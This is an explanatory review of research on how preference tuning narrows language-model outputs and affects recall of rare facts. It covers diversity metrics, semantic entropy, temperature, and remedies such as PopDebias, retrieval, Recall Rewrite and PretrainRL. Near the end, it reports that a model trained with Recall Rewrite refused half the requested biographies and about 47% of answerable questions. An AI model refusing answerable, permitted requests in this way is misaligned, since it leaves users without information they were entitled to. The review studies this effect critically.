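A model's correct answers can also become more alike without the model losing accuracy. All correct solutions to a given GSM8K problem end in the same number, so the narrowing affects only how the model explains its working. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%. Think was already more accurate than that with a single answer, and voting raised its accuracy only from 93.0% to 93.4%.

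### More good answers despite more repetition

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety is useful only among answers of acceptable quality. Their basic score is the number of different valid answers divided by the number sampled. For example, if a base model writes 32 programs, of which 8 work and 7 of those do different things, it scores 7/32, or 22%. If a tuned model writes 24 working programs out of 32, and 12 of those do different things, it scores 12/32, or 38%, even though half of its working programs are repeats.

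The researchers tested this on 108 programming tasks that specified the input but left the program's purpose open. A program counted as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results. For 100 story prompts, the researchers used GPT-4.1 mini to judge the stories' quality and similarity. They tested base, SFT and preference-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, including Tülu 3.

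Preference-tuned models scored higher than base models on both programs and stories. They also scored higher than SFT models, though for DPO on programs the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). Among working programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models did, but they still produced more distinct working programs because many more of their programs worked.

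Part of the measured gain may reflect quality alone. The researchers also define a pairwise score that counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model whose share of working programs rose from zero to half would gain about 50 points on that score, even if all its working programs were identical.

The result doesn't apply to questions with a single correct answer. On the award question, 32 samples can contain at most one distinct correct name, so the basic score is either 1/32 or zero. Its average over many such questions is pass@32 divided by 32. Tuning could therefore increase the number of distinct good stories while reducing the share of obscure facts that appear in any of a model's samples.

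### When the missing answer was the right one

Sharpening the answers to the award question reduces their variety by the same amount whichever name is right. This removes only errors if the most common name is right, but makes the right name rarer if it isn't the most common one.

Olmo 3 gives a partial test of this on TruthfulQA, where the familiar answer is often wrong. The table comes from the same study.

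| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Embedding diversity | One answer correct | At least one of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.353 | 10.0% | 28.5% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.327 | 9.4% | 24.0% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.158 | 8.2% | 20.8% |
| Instruct, final | 0.115 | 8.1% | 19.6% |
| Think, after SFT | 0.119 | 9.7% | 21.5% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.074 | 7.0% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 0.075 | 8.6% | 19.3% |

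The share of questions with at least one correct answer fell by about nine points from the base model to each final model. With 817 questions, that drop is too large to be chance. On GSM8K the same measure stayed between 94% and 97% in every version, so the tuned models' answers became more uniform there, but the models could still produce correct ones. The six RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's diversity on TruthfulQA and found a correct answer to 28–31% of the questions.

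However, diversity and access to correct answers did not change together. DPO halved Instruct's diversity but lowered its 16-sample score by only 3.2 points. In Think, reinforcement learning raised the 16-sample score by 5.5 points without changing diversity. Most of the diversity that DPO removed from Instruct must therefore have been among answers that the test marked wrong, or among different correct answers to the same question.

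The scoring and sampling methods also leave some doubt about the loss. Only 7–10% of single answers counted as correct, a rate so low that the scoring rule probably rejects many true answers in unexpected wording. If tuned models give longer explanations, the rule may reject more of their answers. The researchers also sampled at settings that favour likely tokens, so a model may still be able to give an answer that didn't appear in 16 samples.

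They argue that uniformity makes errors worse on TruthfulQA, because voting, which picks the most common of 16 sampled answers, was correct less often than a single answer. Their results don't link this drop to tuning, since voting lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in the base model and by only 0.1 in the final Instruct model.

Pass@k can detect the loss of a question's only correct answer but not every kind of narrowing. As *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out, it depends only on how often samples are correct. If "quince" and "apple" are both correct and a model stops saying "quince" and always says "apple", its pass@k doesn't change. Pass@k does detect the loss Khalil and Mourad reported for Gemma 3, where the tuned model found the right area for fewer questions.

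Increasing variety can also bring back correct answers. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on a varied set of their own samples, without checking which ones were correct. On three programming tests, with 100 or more attempts per problem, the fine-tuned models solved more problems at least once than the original models did, including some that the original models had not solved. A user can run all the programs and keep one that works, but can't test a list of possible award winners this way.

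### Ten answers with the same meaning

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often ten answers to a TruthfulQA question all fell into one cluster. This happened on 1.0% of 200 questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruct version. The average number of clusters per question fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

The effect was much smaller in a comparison of training stages. For Mistral-7B and two models tuned from it, the rate was 0% before tuning, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO (0, 3 and 8 of 200 questions). Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not. But the average number of clusters fell by about the same amount at each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 to 8.01.

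Tülu 3 hardly changed. Its rate was 0% after SFT and 0.5% (a single question) after DPO and RLVR, while its average number of clusters rose from 9.02 to 9.31. Qwen has not released an SFT-only checkpoint of Qwen3-14B, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced its 28.5%. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* notes that studies disagree about which tuning method narrows a model's answers, and about whether a given method narrows or widens them.

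The 28.5% figure also depends on the clustering rule. Liu's main rule breaks each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and joins two answers if they share at least 40% of their combined pairs. This compares spelling more than meaning. Replacing one name in a long sentence leaves most of the pairs unchanged, so a right and a wrong answer can land in the same cluster. When Liu used language models to test whether the same Qwen answers implied each other, the rate was only 6–9%.

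Clustering by embeddings gave much higher rates than clustering by character overlap. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate was 1.0% by character overlap on 200 questions, but 78% and 92% with two embedding models on 50 questions. Liu also reports that on the full test the rate rose from 28% to 55% as the required character overlap rose from 0.3 to 0.5. A stricter rule should group fewer answers together and so lower the rate, so either the figures or the description of the rule must be wrong.

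The rate also depends on answer length. Liu cut most answers off after 40 tokens. On 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens lowered Qwen's rate from 32% to 8%, partly because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. The gap between Qwen's base and instruct versions is still large when the same rule is applied to both, so the instruct model's answers probably are more uniform. The clusters don't show whether the answers that disappeared were correct.

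### Why agreement stops signalling error

Some systems use repeated sampling to detect mistakes. If a model names a different winner each time it is asked who won, the names are probably guesses, so the system treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Semantic entropy measures disagreement as −Σ s ln s, where s is the share of samples in each cluster of answers with the same meaning. Ten answers split evenly between two names give 0.69, and ten answers with the same name give 0.

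Sharpening weakens this signal. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% when that answer is right and 60% when it is wrong. Ten samples all agree on 11% of the questions where the preferred answer is right and 0.6% of those where it is wrong, so full agreement is good evidence that the answer is right. Sharpening with γ = 10 raises the probabilities to 99.9999% and 98.3%. Ten samples now agree almost always when the preferred answer is right and 84% of the time when it is wrong. The underlying probabilities still differ, but ten samples are too few to reveal the difference.

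Qwen3-14B-Instruct's sampled answers formed a single cluster on 40% of the 790 questions in Liu's version of TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy is zero on all of those questions, so its AUROC there is exactly 0.5 and it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Liu also measured the average uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.603 on the same questions. Across all 790 questions, that measure scored 0.599 and semantic entropy scored 0.548.

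None of these scores is high. TruthfulQA contains many questions that models answer confidently but incorrectly, and a small language model graded the answers, which introduces grading errors. On GSM8K, a measure based on token probabilities reached 0.724. All the scores come from tuned models, so they don't show how useful agreement among the base model's samples would have been.

A single cluster isn't a sign of error either. When asked what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds, one model answered ten times that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body, which is true. Agreement between answers doesn't help distinguish true from false when a model repeats both equally consistently.

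### Why a higher temperature recovers little

Temperature is a setting that adjusts a model's token probabilities when it answers. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, which flattens the probabilities when T is above 1 and sharpens them when T is below 1. In Liu's test on 50 questions, however, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered Qwen's single-cluster rate only from 62% to 38%.

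In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that temperature often fails to restore variety because models are miscalibrated. They use "calibration" to describe how a model distributes probability among tokens, not how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A model has good "order calibration" if every token that can lead to a valid answer is more likely than every token that can't. It has good "shape calibration" if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers it leads to.

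When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to name a random city, it answered "Valparaíso, Chile" most of the time. Every real city is a valid answer, so the problem is how unevenly the model spreads probability among valid answers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a similar problem when asked to name a random US state. The researchers then limited sampling at each step to the model's top-ranked tokens, setting the cutoff to the number of valid next tokens but not specifying which tokens were valid. With that cutoff and a suitable temperature, the model named all the states about equally often and gave no invalid answers, because it already ranked the valid tokens above the invalid ones.

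On open-ended prompts such as stories and jokes, valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the ranking, so raising the temperature or keeping more tokens lets in nonsense along with good alternatives. The researchers tried a filter that kept only tokens a judge model marked valid for the first two positions of each answer. Embedding diversity averaged 0.40 with this filter, compared with 0.33 for the best standard filter. Results varied widely around both averages, but the gap suggests that ordinary sampling misses good answers the model could give.

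These losses compound over a long answer. In the researchers' simplified model, requiring almost every answer to be valid cuts diversity at least in half at each point where several next tokens would be valid. A story has many more such points than a person's name, so this mechanism should reduce variety much more in stories than in short factual answers. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not determine how much of the miscalibration comes from preference training and how much from pretraining or other tuning.

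On the award question, the model gets the order wrong by ranking a famous wrong name above Sugeno, and no temperature puts Sugeno first. If sharpening with γ = 4 has moved the famous name to 94% and Sugeno to 6%, a temperature of 4 restores the original 60% and 30%. Higher temperatures bring the two closer together but also make other wrong names more likely.

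## Trials of remedies

Because a higher temperature recovers so little, researchers have tried new prompts, corrections to a model's probabilities, and different training examples and objectives. Some of these remedies aim to restore variety, which is enough for a question with many right answers, such as naming a fruit. The award question has only one right answer, so variety helps only if someone can pick the true name from the model's answers. Other remedies try to make true answers more likely or false claims rarer.

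### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* attributes the loss of variety to typicality bias and proposes a prompt as the remedy. The user adds "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities" before a request such as "Tell me a joke about coffee". The model then lists five jokes, each with a stated probability. To get more jokes, the user repeats the request, because quality drops when the list gets too long. A user who wants stranger answers can ask only for responses below a chosen probability.

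The idea is that a sharpened model gives the most typical response to any request. If asked for one joke, it would give a well-known one. In the paper's example, five separate requests all produced the same pun about coffee getting mugged. The most typical response to a request for a distribution of jokes would be a varied list, which should resemble the range of jokes in the pretraining text.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as direct prompting and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The gains were larger for more capable models. Khalil and Mourad avoided the problem by prompting the base model, but users of commercial assistants rarely have access to base models.

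These gains don't show that the probabilities matter, because direct prompting produces only one answer at a time. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts for one answer, two answers or all the answers the model can give. Asking for all of them produced the most varied set, so a plain request for a full list may provide much of the benefit.

They used that prompt to test 18 open models. On 23 questions with a fixed list of valid answers, such as the countries of North America, the best model gave 96.9% of the valid answers. So a model that always says "apple" when asked for one fruit can probably still say "quince" when asked for many. Open-ended requests were much harder. The best single model reached 23.8% of the maximum score for variety and quality combined, and a program that chose a model for each request raised this to 26.3%.

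None of this shows better recall of rare facts. *Verbalized Sampling* reports no loss of factual accuracy, but that only rules out harm. On the award question, a list of five names might include Sugeno, but at least four would be wrong. The stated probabilities wouldn't identify the right name if the model still assigned a higher probability to the famous researcher.

### Dividing out popularity

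*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) presents PopDebias, a method for re-ranking a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. The method treats the model's probability for an option as the product of a preference for popular names and a belief about what is true, then tries to divide out the preference.

Suppose the model gives option i a probability p_i, and Pop_i is the option's popularity based on Wikipedia page views. PopDebias calculates a weight for each option and rescales the results to sum to 1:

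w_i = 1 − b · Pop_i / Pop_max

q_i = p_i · w_i / Σ p_j · w_j

Pop_max is the popularity of the most popular option, and b sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers fit a small regression model on a sample of questions with known answers to estimate b for each question from the popularity of the options and the language model's confidence. The last step mixes q with equal probabilities for all options, which reduces overconfidence without changing the options' ranking.

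The paper gives an example with b = 0.732. The last column shows q, before the mixing step.

| Option | Popularity | Original probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
| B (wrong) | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C (right) | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D (wrong) | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

The correction changes the model's choice from A to C. If A had been right, the same correction would have introduced an error.

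Abdallah and colleagues tested the method on 22 open models and 12,210 questions. They wrote several versions of each question with the same right answer but different wrong options. The table gives average accuracy.

| Wrong options | Before | After PopDebias |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| The most popular available, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
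| A range of popularity, all more popular than the right answer | 42.4% | 64.5% |
| One very popular, two of medium popularity | 40.1% | 55.9% |
| Less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The largest gain for any model was 54.1 percentage points, in a test with very popular wrong options. Such gains are misleading because the right answer is always the least popular option in the second and third rows. A program that always picked the least popular option would score 100%. The seven-point gain with random wrong options is more realistic but probably still too high. The researchers had dropped every question that lacked three wrong candidates more popular than the right answer, so this version also favored a penalty on popularity.

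Before correction, models were right about 43–44% of the time whether the wrong options were all more popular or all less popular than the right one. This also casts doubt on how much popularity matters. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong options can be easier to rule out.

The same study compares Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a preference-trained model built from Mistral-7B. For both, the correlation between answering correctly and choosing a popular option was −0.87. Any model that makes mistakes will have a strongly negative correlation when every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so the matching figures do not show that preference training left a bias unchanged.

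Accuracy changed little, by about −4 to +4 points, when the researchers warned four models in the prompt that popular options might be wrong or asked them to consider each option step by step.

### Looking the fact up

Retrieval can supply facts the model has never stored. A search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model answers from those passages. Mallen and colleagues, who built PopQA, found that retrieval helped most with little-known subjects. On popular subjects, a misleading passage could make the model wrong where it would have been right without retrieval, so they proposed searching only when a subject's popularity is below a threshold. Soudani and colleagues compared retrieval with fine-tuning on generated questions, and retrieval did far better on the least popular subjects.

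Nearly all of Olmo 3 7B Instruct's correct answers on SimpleQA came from using search. None of Yang and colleagues' training methods helped on that test. Becker and colleagues also consider retrieval or further pretraining a better way to add knowledge than supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Retrieval also helps raters judge truth during preference training. When Wu and colleagues gave raters passages containing the answer, training on the raters' preferences reduced factual errors. Retrieval fails if no source exists or the search can't find one, which is most likely for the most obscure facts.

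### Removing unknown facts from the training answers

SFT can teach a model to guess if the example answers contain facts that the base model hasn't learned. Becker and colleagues tried several ways to remove such facts from human-written answers to 3,468 OpenAssistant prompts, and trained the Qwen3-4B base model on each version.

Two of the methods came from earlier work. FLAME replaces the human answer to a factual prompt with the base model's own answer. UNIT-cut keeps the human answer but deletes claims that the base model considers improbable. Becker and colleagues added two more. Evidence Rewrite takes an answer from the base model, checks each claim against Wikipedia and has another model write a new answer from the supported claims. Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model knows each claim:

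1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. The claim stays if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the rejected claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the factual claims passed this test. The table shows the trained models' results on the same biography and WildHalu tests used for Olmo 3.

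| Training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported, biographies | Share supported, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited human answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 73.0% |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 84.2% |

Recall Rewrite gave the highest share of supported claims, but the model refused to write half the biographies and made half as many supported claims as the ordinary SFT model. Most of its refusals were for people about whom the ordinary SFT model had made false claims, so the biographies it did write should have been the easier ones. They still averaged only about ten supported claims each, the same as after ordinary SFT. The method probably removed some true details from those answers too.

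UNIT-cut was better at keeping true claims. The number of supported claims hardly changed, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 6,100. The counts don't separate well-known supported claims from obscure ones, so neither method has been shown to improve recall of rare facts.

Becker and colleagues also tested whether unknown claims were the cause. They changed only how many of the factual claims in the training data were known to the base model, keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed.

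| Known claims in the training answers | Biographies refused | Supported claims in biographies | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| Half | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| All | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

Removing only some of the unknown claims from the training answers barely changed the share of claims that were supported. The number of refusals rose sharply only when the training answers contained none. Kang and colleagues' experiment suggests why, since their models learned to abstain only when the training examples paired "I don't know" with unfamiliar questions. If other training answers state facts the model doesn't know, the training no longer consistently teaches it to refuse unfamiliar questions.

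### Preference pairs based on facts

Developers can also correct the preference data by having a program check the facts instead of asking raters which answer they like. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) had two Llama chat models write biographies of famous people, several per person. A program measured the share of supported claims in each biography, and in each pair the biography with the higher share became the preferred answer. The researchers trained each model on about 2,700 pairs with DPO and four related methods.

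The table gives the DPO results for Llama 3 8B. The first two score columns show the share of supported claims, and the last two show accuracy. False-premise questions contain a mistake that the model should point out.

| Training | Biographies | Open-ended explanations | False-premise questions | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 74.3% |
| Biography pairs | 91.9% | 72.3% | 56.0% | 70.2% |
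| Biography and single-fact pairs | 90.7% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 77.3% |
| Biography and trivia pairs | 91.8% | 71.7% | 50.2% | 77.9% |

Training on biographies improved the biographies written but reduced the models' accuracy on short factual questions. For Llama 2 7B, this accuracy fell from 68.1% to 65.1%. Accuracy on questions with false premises fell by 27 points for Llama 3 but rose by 13 points for Llama 2.

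Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "under-alignment", meaning that training had too little effect on new kinds of prompt. They checked how often training changed the ranking of the tokens Llama 2 produced. Such changes were less than a third as common in open-ended explanations as in biographies. They suspect that a single label for a whole biography doesn't identify which of its dozens of claims were false. Under-alignment could explain the small gains on explanations, but not the false-premise results, which changed a great deal.

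To give more precise feedback, the researchers split the biographies into single facts and repeatedly asked the model whether each one was true. When its answers varied, they paired a right verdict with a wrong one. Adding about 2,000 of these pairs raised Llama 3's accuracy on short questions above its starting level and recovered less than half of what it had lost on questions with false premises. Pairs made from trivia questions did slightly better on short questions but worse on false premises. The training biographies were all of famous people, so the results may not apply to obscure people.

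### Keeping the variety of pretraining

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the variety that models lose during SFT, before preference training begins. The example answers used in SFT cover a narrower range of subjects than web text, and a model trained to imitate them learns this narrow range too. The method is meant to teach the model how to answer without changing the range of subjects it writes about.

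One remedy puts short tags before each pretraining passage to describe its topic, people, places and other features. The example answers in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also have tags, but the loss excludes those tags, so the model isn't directly trained to imitate their narrow range. Given a prompt, the trained model generates tags, then writes an answer to fit them. One such model chose Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein for a "Once upon a time" story.

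Springer and colleagues trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters from scratch and measured the entropy of features such as setting and genre across many stories. Higher entropy means the stories differ more. For the largest model, entropy was 8.56 in the base version, 6.88 after ordinary SFT and 8.30 with annotations, so annotations prevented about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge tests, which don't focus on rare facts, was 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% after ordinary SFT.

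Both parts of the method were necessary. Diversity stayed close to the ordinary SFT level if the model had not seen tags during pretraining or did not generate them before answering.

The researchers recommend tags for choices that the prompt leaves open. In mathematics, for example, a tag could describe the approach to a proof but not the final answer. A tag that named the winner of the Rosenblatt Award would only move the guess to an earlier step. If the base model was more likely to name the famous researcher, it would usually put that name in the tag too.

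### Changing what preference training rewards

Preference matching, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, replaces the KL penalty with a reward for spreading probability over many answers. The model maximises the average of r(x, y) − log π(y | x), which gives

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

The sum covers all possible answers y′. The reference model no longer appears in the solution, so the trained model's odds match the raters' odds. If 70% of raters prefer apples to oranges, the trained model is 7/3 times as likely to answer apples as oranges, whatever the base model favoured.

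Without the reference model, however, only the reward separates normal sentences from the huge number of nonsensical ones, so the researchers apply the method only to answers that resemble natural language. They measured how far the trained models' probabilities diverged from the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence was 2.23 with standard RLHF and 1.57 with preference matching. For OPT-1.3B, it was 1.16 with standard RLHF and 0.68 with preference matching.

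Matching raters' preferences more closely doesn't make a model more truthful. If 70% of raters choose the Sahara as the largest desert and 30% choose Antarctica, the correct answer, preference matching produces a model that names the Sahara 70% of the time. If raters have no idea who won the 2010 award and no typicality bias, each of the three names gets a probability of one-third. The probability of Sugeno, the correct answer, rises from 30% to 33%, but that of the obscure wrong name rises from 10% to 33%.

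Slocum and colleagues' diversity-aware method keeps the reference model but gives separate weights to the two parts of the KL penalty. If h is the weight on spreading probability and k is the weight on staying close to the reference model, the solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ exp([r(x, y) + k log π_ref(y | x)] / h)

Standard RLHF sets both weights to β. In the award example with α = β = 0.1, raising h to 0.2 cancels the sharpening and restores the original 60%, 30% and 10%. But h acts like temperature applied to whole answers. It divides every answer's score by the same number, so it can't change their order, and the famous name stays first.

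Lowering k reduces the reference model's influence, which can change the order of the answers. This helps only if the reward model ranks the true answer higher. If raters can't recognise the true answer, changing k doesn't supply the missing information.

### PretrainRL and its test questions

In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) target common wrong answers that the base model ranks above the correct one. They have the base model list its most likely answers to each question, then count the most common wrong ones for each type of question. They build pairs in which the correct answer is preferred and one of 20 common wrong answers is rejected. Training combines the DPO loss on these pairs with the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer, so it lowers the probability of the wrong answer and directly raises that of the correct one.

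The table shows PopQA results for the Qwen3-4B base model. The last column gives the share of questions with a correct answer among the model's 50 highest-ranked candidates.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct answer among 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% |
| DPO only | 9.7% | 18.1% |
| Next-token training only | 30.0% | 60.4% |
| PretrainRL | 37.7% | 66.4% |

DPO alone made the model less accurate, even though every preferred answer was correct. This is consistent with likelihood displacement, which the next-token loss counteracts by directly training the model to give the correct answer a higher probability.

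The model was tested on the same questions it was trained on, so the rise from 13.1% to 37.7% does not show that it became better at recalling facts in general. The researchers repeated their set of 12,518 PopQA questions three times to make about 38,000 training examples. The model still got 62% of the questions wrong after seeing each answer at least three times.

The comparison with next-token training is fairer because both versions saw the same facts. Making common wrong answers less likely added about eight points. Larger models benefited more from the full method, with Qwen3-14B rising from 19.4% to 63.4%. These results suggest that PretrainRL is useful for teaching a chosen list of facts. Yang and colleagues' test of RLVR is better evidence of improved recall because they removed the training facts from the test questions.

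Liu, Lv and colleagues also applied the method to the tuned version of Qwen3-4B. That model started at 10.7%, slightly below the base model, and reached 33.2%. They take the lower final score as a sign that tuned models are harder to change.

### False answers, refusals and computation

Promoting rare answers produces new errors when the popular answer was right. Suppose a model always gives the popular answer and is right on 80% of questions. To raise accuracy, a correction that sometimes switches to a rarer answer must be more than four times as likely to switch when the popular answer is wrong as when it is right. The ratio must be higher still if the correction sometimes replaces one wrong answer with another. PopDebias gained 2.5 points when the right answer was meant to be the most popular option, but this doesn't fully test the risk, because the researchers used the random version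 for questions without enough less popular wrong options.

Training for caution can instead make a model refuse answerable questions. Becker and colleagues tested their models on a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones about invented things. After Recall Rewrite, the model refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 51% after ordinary SFT. The published scores imply that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, up from 24%. Better calibration might reduce these refusals, and Xie and colleagues found that SFT can restore calibration after reinforcement learning.

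PretrainRL also affected other skills. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 2.7 points on school mathematics and 5.7 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but raised it by 2.8 on harder mathematics. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts did far more damage, lowering the school mathematics score from 83.6% to 0.5%.

The remedies also differ in how much computation and model access they need. PopDebias requires only a little arithmetic after the model has answered, but it needs a list of answer options and access to their probabilities. Verbalized sampling needs no special access, but the model has to write several answers when the user may want only one. Retrieval adds a search and a longer prompt each time it is used.

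Recall Rewrite requires ten answers from the base model for every factual claim in the training data, and another model must check each answer. Developers do this only once, but Becker and colleagues say it takes too much computation for large training sets. Annotation training takes the most computation to adopt, because a language model must tag the pretraining text and the developer must then pretrain a new model on it.
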